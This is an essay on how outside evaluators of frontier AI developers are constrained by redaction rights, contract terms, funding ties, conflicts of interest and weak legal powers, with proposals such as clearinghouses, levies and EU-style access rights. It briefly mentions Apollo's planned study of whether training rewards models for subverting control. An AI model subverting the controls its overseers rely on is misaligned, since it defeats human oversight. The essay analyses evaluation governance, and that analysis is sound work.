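Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the longer assessment and Anthropic's safety policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The timing suggests that a heavily redacted report can still be worth publishing, though it does not prove that METR's work caused the announcement.

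### What OpenAI's evaluators may publish

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information" from its report, but Transluce keeps editorial control. Anthropic, by contrast, can cut material from METR's assessment unilaterally. If Transluce objects to a request, its final appeal is to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's side probably still makes the final decision.

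Apollo has somewhat better protection. It will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards models for subverting control and the other on tests, internal use and detection. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

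The right to tell readers about such limits, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency", works best when evaluators use standard wording in every report, as METR does in the redaction statements at the top of its publications. Readers can then quickly see that METR's study of four companies was nearly complete and its November assessment was not. But METR found some of the November cuts hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

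The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a much bigger restriction. Such a ban could hide findings like those in METR's assessment. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Anthropic let METR publish that comparison, but Transluce could not publish the equivalent about OpenAI.

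OpenAI may reasonably want to keep unreleased products secret. But Transluce could describe a model's behaviour without giving its name, size or release date, and a rule that allowed this would still keep secret most of what a competitor could use.

Under the most unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to give an attestation, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

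Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August. Apollo could check the logs for a gap and, if it found one, publish the fact on that evidence. If it had no access to the logs, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account and, if OpenAI refused, report the refusal. The rule is tolerable for facts like this and may even improve the report, because engineers sometimes misremember.

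This approach works badly for opinions. If an engineer says that everyone on the team thought a test was too easy, there may be no log of it, and a company is unlikely to attest to it. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a claim, but a careful description of the claim might identify the engineer. METR's report on Anthropic included useful remarks about skipped experiments and hiring. If Apollo had heard the same remarks at OpenAI, it would have needed OpenAI's approval to publish them.

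Staff often talk more freely when they know that a casual remark will not appear in print, as OpenAI could argue, but anonymity achieves the same thing without giving the company control. An evaluator could report that three of the eight engineers it interviewed had doubts about a test, and leave out anything that would identify them. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Under the attestation rule, evaluators can still learn about a blind spot in conversation, but they may be unable to tell anyone else how they found it.

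### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced the pilots, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

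The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from the two sides' public statements which account is right, and both could be partly right. Someone whose job is to brief an outside investigator handles sensitive information every day, and can break a rule about it while trying to do the job well. A company is entitled to enforce such rules, and an evaluator that receives material it should not have may lose the trust of other developers.

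The effect on other employees depends less on who is right in the dispute. An engineer who knows of a problem and is meeting METR next week has seen a colleague, whose job included talking to METR, lose that job in a dispute over how to do it. The safest course for the engineer is to answer METR's questions and volunteer nothing. An evaluator would find this hard to detect, because a cautious engineer sounds much like one who has nothing to report.

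The list of pre-approved employees in Apollo's pilot may help a little, since the people on it know they are allowed to talk. They also need a written promise that the company will not punish them for anything they tell a named evaluator in good faith about safety, even if they misjudge what is confidential. In return, the evaluator could promise to keep such material to itself until the company has had a chance to object. OpenAI could still punish someone who sent the same material to a competitor.

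### Where whistleblower law applies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of these employees, namely those at frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

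The protection depends on who receives the information. SB 53 covers reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to an outside evaluator, even one who works in the company's offices. An engineer could therefore have legal protection for telling the attorney general about a danger but none under this law for telling METR, which would probably understand it better. The dismissed researchers would have to show that California's law covered their jobs and that OpenAI fired them for a protected report, and talking to METR would not count as one.

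Much of what a scientific reviewer needs to know also falls below the legal threshold. An employee who knew that Anthropic had followed up only the five worrying answers to its staff survey would have had important information for METR, but could hardly have called it a specific and substantial danger to the public. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from public records requests, so other scientists may never learn what an employee tells the attorney general.

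The European Union's whistleblower directive, which the EU's AI Act extends to breaches of that act, is broader. It protects contractors' staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time. But it too covers only breaches of law, and running a poor experiment usually doesn't break the law.

Legislators could close part of the gap by adding accredited evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Embedded evaluators would be especially suitable because they already work under confidentiality rules and know enough to tell a serious warning from a misunderstanding.

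### Better terms

The quickest improvement would be to narrow the grounds for redaction. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so a developer with the right to remove "any non-public information" can remove almost anything. A contract could instead allow a cut only if the passage would help an attacker, expose someone's personal data or reveal a particular technique that competitors lack. The developer would give the evaluator a written reason for each cut and, where possible, offer a substitute, such as a range if an exact estimate of algorithmic progress would reveal too much.

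Apollo's rule bars OpenAI from asking for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. This is a good start, but the rule is hard to enforce. When an embarrassing finding concerns a training method, OpenAI can truthfully say that the method is secret and ask for the cut on that ground.

Time limits would help with that problem. A technique that gives Anthropic a lead today may be common knowledge in a year, and there would then be no reason to hide it. The contract could require the developer to release each redacted passage after 12 months unless it shows that the passage is still dangerous or commercially valuable. The release would come too late to affect a decision about the current model, but it would let other scientists compare METR's judgement with the evidence and with what happened next, such as whether a bottleneck did appear. Cotra argues that publishing evidence is how outsiders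 can tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly with its host, and late evidence is still useful for that.

Publication delays also need a short time limit. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, a report delayed by three months now misses about as much progress on benchmarks as one delayed by six months did before October 2025.

A neutral arbiter could settle disputes that narrow rules leave open. Courts sometimes appoint an independent expert to read confidential documents and decide which parts the other side may see. An arbiter between METR and Anthropic could have read the passages on bottlenecks and decided within days whether a two-sentence summary would help a competitor. The arbiter would need technical knowledge, good security and no stake in either organisation, and few people meet all three requirements. The developer would also have to accept the decision as binding.

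The board committee that hears Transluce's appeals is not neutral, but Transluce will give it the complete, unredacted findings, including those about internal-only models. OpenAI's executives therefore cannot keep bad news from the people who are supposed to supervise them. Every developer could adopt this arrangement immediately, since directors are already entitled to see the company's secrets. However, directors can receive an alarming report, decide that management is handling the problem and say nothing in public.

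A regulator would be more likely to act on a full report, provided it had staff who could understand one. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. Routinely filing reports in confidence with a technical agency would probably be more useful than a subpoena, because the agency could compare reports from several developers and notice when one had removed something the others published.

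Neither a board nor a regulator can replace scientific criticism by people who are free to publish. But a second group of evaluators could read the same unredacted evidence, without first seeing METR's estimate, and publish its own. If one group estimated 2 and the other 1.3, readers would learn that evaluators can disagree substantially about what the hidden evidence shows, even without seeing it themselves.

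## Who chooses and pays the reviewers

A second opinion on hidden evidence is most valuable when the developer did not choose the reviewer. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, and 68% of these evaluations were the developers' own. The rest came from a few organisations that appear repeatedly across developers, and some of these organisations receive funding from developers they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. The map includes only ties that evaluators and funders disclose.

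### Influence without instructions

A developer can shift its reviewers' conclusions by choosing whom to invite back, without asking anyone for a favorable review. Suppose eight honest evaluators assess the same borderline safety case, and four accept it. The next year, the developer invites those four back and replaces the others with four newcomers, two of whom would also accept it. Six of the eight now accept the case, and replacing the other two the same way would make it seven. No evaluator has changed their mind or toned down their criticism, and the managers who chose them may sincerely believe that they kept the people who understood the work best.

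Evaluators can also see which of their peers developers invite back. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes evaluators as subordinate to developers because they depend on them for access to the models. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic don't seem deferential, but METR has also warned that it could lose access if it objects to redactions.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe several financial pressures on assessors. A small organisation may come to rely on regular contracts from one developer. An assessor who used to work for a developer may own shares they cannot yet sell, and others may hope for a job there. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing, where such incentives bias findings towards what management wants. They also cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor,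 Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Enron could have put pressure on Andersen by cutting the consulting work, without arguing about the audit, which is a good reason for the open letter's ban on other significant business with a developer.

Free computing can have the same effect as a fee. OpenAI is supplying computing credits to Apollo for its pilot, and few nonprofits could easily replace them. If the credits arrive in instalments, the developer can see early results before deciding whether to provide the next one.

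Evaluators that refuse developers' money still need other funding. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). In September Stan reported that the next wave of philanthropic money, estimated at $40 billion a year, depended on two companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic went public in November. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that the pledge names no recipients, so any AI safety organisation can hope to receive some of the money.

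Suppose a foundation holds $4 billion of a developer's shares. A report that lowers the share price by 1% would cost it $40 million, more than Redwood's whole grant. The foundation may not mind, and funders who fear a catastrophe might even prefer alarming reports, which justify their giving. But the staff of an evaluator it supports can work out the loss themselves, and this could influence them even if the foundation never mentions it.

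*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close ties between a supposedly independent UN panel on AI and donors who had financed the companies the panel assessed.

### What AEF-1 asks

AEF-1 is an attempt by evaluators to set out what independence requires. Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the forum is a network of twelve organisations, which Transluce founded and chairs. AEF-1 comes with a checklist, which METR filled in for its study of AI agents at four companies.

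The phrase "sufficient technical access" does not specify a level of access. The checklist lets readers see how an evaluator answered each question, but not problems that the questions do not cover.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Its detailed questions include one about equity, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and one about staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. AEF-1 therefore forbids control by the developer but allows most other ties if the evaluator discloses them.

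The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has attacked both the AEF-1 standard and the organisations behind it. In November, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the forum members' links to AI companies and their investors in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. In a sequel on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman complained that AEF-1's 39 references include nothing from the large literature on conflicts of interest. About a third of the references are to work by AEF-1's writers.

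### Past and future employers

The question about employment covers only people who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left last month can answer no, and so can someone with a pending job offer. Scientific journals usually consider a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

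One of Bak-Coleman's three examples is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator had been in talks with the company about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". The answer was correct, but only because the question doesn't cover job talks. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the talks is METR's own disclosure, which went beyond what the checklist required. The evaluator was probably the team member who had declined an offer and whose work a colleague checked. The example reflects badly on AEF-1 but fairly well on METR, which could have answered "No" and disclosed nothing more.

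Luke Hewitt had a closer tie to the work under review. Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, is listed as a contributor on the system card for its GPT-4o model, and later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. Hewitt's website discloses the consulting, and the experience may well have improved the report. Still, readers deserve to know that one of the people judging a model had helped its developer study it, and asking reviewers only about their current jobs would not reveal this.

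The third example is Tom Cunningham, who moved from OpenAI to METR. Cunningham is credited for evaluations and infrastructure on METR's study of four companies, which covered OpenAI and appeared eight months after Cunningham left the company. The study's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the OpenAI job, which would have remained relevant for another three years under the *PNAS* rule. Cunningham's farewell message criticised OpenAI, so any bias could run against the company, but that possibility should also be disclosed.

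### Competitors, relatives and donors

Section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under study but not by its rivals. In principle, OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed OpenAI's equity. The nearest real case is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

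An investor in that position might gain if OpenAI's models looked unsafe, which is the opposite of the usual worry. OpenAI presumably knew about the investment, but readers of Goodfire's findings need to be told. When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with links to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations affected. An AI evaluator could likewise let a person with a conflict of interest explain the technical evidence but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

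AEF-1's questions about family are also narrow, covering only shares that a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant holds directly. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical case in which the checklist's specific questions would not catch any of the conflicts. A brother and sister start an AI company and pitch it to their father as an investment. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While his organisation is evaluating the family company, his sister offers him a highly paid job there. He writes a favourable report and accepts the job.

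The brother's conflicts are obviously relevant, so the general duty in section 2.4 would surely require him to disclose them if he applied it honestly. But the person with the conflict decides what is "relevant", and he has the most reason to get it wrong. METR's internal policy has a better test, which Bak-Coleman quotes in criticizing METR. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. If the answer is at all doubtful, publishing the details would be simplest.

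Donors are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed, and describes a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in the companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move among all of them. Few people would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect BP and Shell if its money came from their investors.

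Readers probably can't accept an evaluator as independent when its donors hold shares in AI companies, unless there is a lot of other evidence. For METR there is some, including its finding that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate. A map of donations and job changes cannot show that any of them altered a result, but Bak-Coleman says the argument based on these ties is about structure and public trust, not anyone's intentions, and on those terms it is a good argument. A hostile reader who discovers a donor's undisclosed shareholding will reasonably wonder what else the evaluator's report left out. Evaluators could list every donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of their income, and ask those donors to declare any large holdings in AI companies.

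### The next invitation

Better disclosure would fix most of the gaps in AEF-1, but not the conflict of interest created by the developer's power to withhold future access. Every evaluator has this conflict, so readers could not use its disclosure to identify which reports it affected.

Longer contracts would reduce the pressure on reviewers who need a company to renew their access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats an evaluator's independence as dependent on its arrangements, such as who controls the computing power and the model. It recommends that access terms be written down, shared with participants and last several years. One of its examples is Kenya's part in an international exercise on testing AI agents, for which the public record does not report how long access lasted or how it could be renewed. If Transluce had a three-year right to study OpenAI's models, which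 OpenAI could end only for a serious security breach, it could write its first report without worrying about losing access before the second, though the pressure would return towards the end of the third year.

The evaluators can fairly say that they did not choose these conditions. Transluce refused a fee for its pilot. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits METR with solving the problem of financial dependence on developers, but not the problem of needing their permission. Qualified people are also scarce, and banning anyone with a recent tie to a developer would leave even fewer.

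That is a good reason for METR to hire Cunningham, but it does not explain leaving the previous job off a checklist. The journals and medical bodies that Bak-Coleman cites mostly ask people to disclose their ties or abstain from a decision, and neither requirement reduces the number of available experts. Bak-Coleman is right on this point. However, the examples don't fully support the charge that AEF-1 covers for "clearly captured" evaluations, because none of them identifies a finding that a conflict of interest changed.

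### Four ways to separate the money from the choice

Several proposals would take the choice of reviewer, or at least the payment, out of the developer's hands.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the reviewer | Who can dismiss the reviewer | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Developers, perhaps with donors | The fund's managers | The fund's managers | Industry gains influence over the managers |
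| Clearinghouse | Developers, through an opt-in fee | A federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, by reassigning the work | Politicians lean on it, or developers opt out |
| Licensed verification bodies | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer, unless the law limits switching; the government, by withdrawing a licence | Verifiers compete to be easy to satisfy |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer, though the developer can change insurers | Insurers compete on price, or ignore losses too big for them to pay |

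Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In July 2025, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for each company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to another developer after a set period.

Even the smallest contribution, $10 million, would pay the staff for more than 35 assessments like METR's at Anthropic. That assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. If a person costs $500,000 a year with overheads, that is around $265,000. Tests that need a lot of computing would cost more. But a fund of this size would soon run out of qualified people to hire, so it should spend some of its early money on training more.

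Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the first money. This is practical, because the forum already has a smaller AI safety fund, but an industry body would then help set up the institution that hires the industry's critics. Contributions would also be voluntary, so a developer unhappy with its assessors could stop paying, which would weaken every other assessment too. A levy fixed by law would prevent this.

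*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. This addresses the problem of the eight evaluators, because a developer could no longer keep the four it liked. The clearinghouse could still take expertise into account, for example by assigning a biosecurity question by lot among qualified teams who know biology.

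The fee in this proposal is opt-in, however, and the developers most in need of scrutiny are the least likely to volunteer. Political pressure is the other danger. The proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and offers accredited private auditors partly as a response. But a White House could still use control over who audits whom to punish one developer or protect another. Publishing fixed assignment rules in advance would make such interference easier to spot.

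### Licences and insurance

The FRONTIER Act has got furthest in Congress, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the government would license independent verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to retain one for continuing assessment. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, explains that a separate auditor would certify that the company follows its framework.

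Separating these jobs is an improvement, because a developer can fully comply with a weak framework. But LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under this bill and similar state proposals, developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers.

Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the model, welcomes a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition can reward speed and technical skill, but it can also reward leniency, because the customer is the company being examined and the public cannot choose a different verifier. If five licensed verifiers would accept a developer's biosecurity tests and a sixth would ask for tests with 320 novices, the sixth will have trouble finding clients.

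The incentive is stronger where a certificate has legal value. Connecticut's new AI law sets up a pilot with up to five verification bodies. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully shield it. A California bill that offered a shield from liability failed this year. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen if a jury were impressed by a certificate that was easy to get.

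A licensing agency could counter this by repeating a sample of each verifier's work and withdrawing licences from the lax ones, but it would need its own money and experts. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers the $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, too small for systematic assessment of models. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes that government examine each developer from the outset, with accredited private verifiers as a possible supplement. This would avoid verifiers competing for business by being lenient, but oversight would depend on whoever runs the government.

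LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire a demanding assessor even if the developer would like a gentler one. This seems a good idea for moderate losses, such as those caused by a chatbot that leaks medical records.

Relying on insurers to demand assessments works less well for the disasters that dominate risk reports. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion in capital and faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $500 billion. The expected loss to society is $500 million a year, but the insurer cannot lose more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. Halving the danger would be worth $250 million a year to the public and $5 million to the insurer. The insurer would therefore have no commercial reason to demand a $20 million assessment that halved it. A government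 could require more capital or put several insurers behind each policy, but no plausible pool could cover the worst cases. Insurers also have little reason to publish what their assessors find, and may ignore harms that rarely lead to a successful lawsuit, such as a chatbot that makes lonely people lonelier.

Of the four, assignment by a clearinghouse does the most to prevent a developer from choosing a sympathetic reviewer, provided the fee is compulsory. Insurance could usefully run alongside the clearinghouse.

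### The Health Effects Institute

An industry can fund research that its critics trust. The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, has studied air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers have traditionally split its core funding about equally. Its founders hoped that neither side could dismiss findings that both had paid for.

The institute consults its funders on its broad research plans but keeps them away from individual studies. A committee of independent scientists invites proposals, picks the research teams and follows their progress. When a study is complete, a different committee examines the report and writes a commentary that is published with it. Members of this second committee had no part in choosing or supervising the study, so they have no earlier decision of their own to defend. The institute's policy is to publish the results,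 whatever they are.

The institute's best-known test came from the Six Cities study. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that, after adjustment for smoking and other factors, the death rate in the most polluted city was 26% higher than in the least polluted one. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on this work when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard would not publish the data because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but it agreed to let the institute organise an independent reanalysis.

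An expert panel chose a new team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked a sample of the data against the original records and repeated the main analysis, which gave 28% instead of 26%. It then tested whether other statistical models or other possible explanations would make the result disappear. The link between pollution and deaths held up, though it was stronger among people with less education. Scientists from the institute's review side examined the work separately before publication in 2000. The institute, whose main funders included vehicle makers, had confirmed a finding that supported tighter pollution limits.

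A similar body could organise a second analysis of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. Developers and a government would pay, one committee would choose the team, and another would review the work.

The comparison fails on access because AI developers own the systems under study, whereas an epidemiologist can measure the air and count deaths in Ohio without Ford's permission. Review may also be too slow, since the reanalysis took about three years and a developer may have withdrawn the model by then. Vehicle makers also faced binding pollution limits that could cost them a great deal, so they had a strong reason to pay for evidence that a regulator would accept. Few of AI developers' claims about risk have such direct consequences.

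Even the Six Cities reanalysis depended on Harvard's consent. Harvard's researchers wanted to defend their result and were confident it would hold up. An AI developer that is less sure of its evidence could refuse to share it.

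## Who can require a study to be done

Selecting reviewers impartially and funding them independently can determine who examines a developer's evidence, but it doesn't give anyone the power to make the developer collect that evidence. If a company has never studied whether its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, someone with authority over it would have to order the study, and hardly anyone in AI has that authority.

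### What developers promise to look for

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether twelve companies' safety frameworks commit them to looking for dangers the frameworks do not already name.

The team, mostly from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the process, and each area counted for a quarter of the total. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion the framework did not mention to 100% for one it met to the highest standard, and wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

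Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. On finding previously unknown risks, nine of the twelve companies scored 0% and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42 had indicated that their adversarial testing might find new risks, and NVIDIA had indicated that it might test for "emerging risks". OpenAI had promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk in an early version of its framework, so a company can make such a commitment.

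Cohere said it left out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves because it considered the existing studies "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Those limitations are a reason to do better studies. If every developer waited for others' research to mature before starting its own, the research might never mature.

These scores measure only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company with a busy team looking for unknown dangers would still score 0% if its framework did not mention the team. The assessment also used Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The standard was demanding, and a company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored only 54%. Even so, a short promise to search for new risks once a year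 would have earned more than zero. Most developers have not committed themselves to looking for unknown dangers, though they may well be doing so.

### Checking whether a company keeps its promises

In a third-party compliance review, an outsider assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. The reviewer turns each promise into a checkable item, called a control, then looks for evidence in organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems. If a framework promises a biological weapons test before every release, the control might be a test report for each model dated before its release.

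Such reviews can do a lot of good. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. In the strictest version they consider, the company would delay some actions until it complied with its framework. Anthropic and G42 have committed to outside compliance reviews. The main danger is a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

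But a company that never promised to look for unknown risks would pass this part of the review without looking for them. In an adequacy review, which covers whether the framework itself is good enough, the reviewer would notice the omission but could not make the company correct it.

### Panels, lists and budgets

One mild remedy is to have an outside panel choose some of a developer's research questions. A panel of doctors, security specialists and social scientists might pick five a year, and one member would probably ask about loneliness. But the developer's managers could ignore the panel's choices, or appoint members unlikely to ask awkward questions.

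A public list of unanswered questions would show when a developer had refused to study one. Anyone could propose a question, an independent editor would remove duplicates, and each developer would have perhaps 60 days to answer or explain why it would not. Coroners in England and Wales use a similar procedure. When a death reveals a continuing danger, the coroner writes to an organisation that could reduce it, and the organisation has 56 days to set out what it will do or why it will do nothing. The law sets no penalty for failing to reply. A developer could also give a minimal explanation, such as that the question was "not a current priority".

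Reserved budgets would remove the excuse that nobody had the money. For example, a developer might set aside 1% of its research computing for questions chosen by outsiders. But its finance department could defeat the purpose by relabelling work the company had already planned as part of that 1%. Moving the money outside the company would prevent this. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) proposes a network of research institutes with their own computing and stable funding. The developer could still refuse to give those institutes the model or the usage records they needed.

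Companies' record on voluntary promises suggests how well these remedies might work. In 2023 the White House began collecting commitments from AI companies on testing, security and research into risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on those commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They averaged 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero.

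A zero is weak evidence of a broken promise, because a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. But the White House had created no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping its measures secret or neglecting them. This makes the public list the best of the three remedies, because it lets anyone see when a company has not answered, even though it cannot force an answer.

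### How drug and chemical regulators order studies

Since 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to require a drug's maker to study a serious risk after the drug is on sale. In 2011 it used this power on four makers of long-acting beta-agonists, asthma drugs that earlier research had linked to deaths. Nobody had settled whether the danger remained when patients also took an inhaled steroid, so the FDA required five trials of the combination. Four were to include 11,700 adults and teenagers each, and the fifth was to include 6,200 children.

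The companies completed four of the trials, with more than 41,000 patients in total, and found no significant increase in serious asthma events. In December 2017 the FDA removed its strongest warning from the combined medicines, which shows that an order of this kind can also help the company. The companies ran the trials themselves, but they could not choose an easier question or a sample too small to answer it. Such an order would have prevented the problem in the imagined virus study, in which the developer recruited 80 novices when it needed 320.

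American chemical law shows how a badly written power to require studies can fail. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to issue a full regulation before it could require a company to test a chemical. It usually had to show first that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without test results. By 2005 the agency had required tests on fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews. In 2016 Congress allowed the agency to order tests without first issuing a regulation, including when it lacks the data for a risk evaluation.

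| | Drugs after approval | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New safety information points to a possible serious risk that routine monitoring cannot settle | The chemical may pose an unreasonable risk, or the EPA lacks data it needs for a decision |
| Order | The FDA requires a study or, if that would not be enough, a clinical trial | The EPA names the companies, the tests and the methods |
| Deadline | A timetable for each study, with regular progress reports | A date for each test result |
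| Penalty | Fines of up to $250,000 per violation, rising to a $10 million limit if the maker persists; selling the drug can become illegal | Up to $37,500 a day for each violation, before adjustment for inflation |
| Public record | The FDA publishes the status of each study | The law limits how much of a health and safety study a company can keep secret |

Compliance is far from perfect. Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017 on 614 studies that the FDA had required, or drug makers had voluntarily agreed to do, in 2009 or 2010. About a fifth had not begun, and only about half were complete. Because some of the studies were voluntary, these figures do not measure the FDA's legal power alone. Still, the public can see which drug studies are late, whereas it cannot see which research AI developers have quietly dropped.

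The fines are small for a large drug company. The greater threat is losing the right to sell the drug. AI developers don't need a comparable licence to release a model, so a law that copied only the fines would be much weaker than the drug law.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act comes closest to granting a power to order studies. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and to assess "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

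Under Article 91 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, officials can request a developer's documents and any further information they need to assess its compliance. If the documents are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 also allows them to test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. A developer that withholds information or access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101.

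The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to include the model's weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. OpenAI's embedded evaluators have nothing like this. The Commission appoints the experts, though the developer can object to one who lacks independence or competence. When judging independence, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

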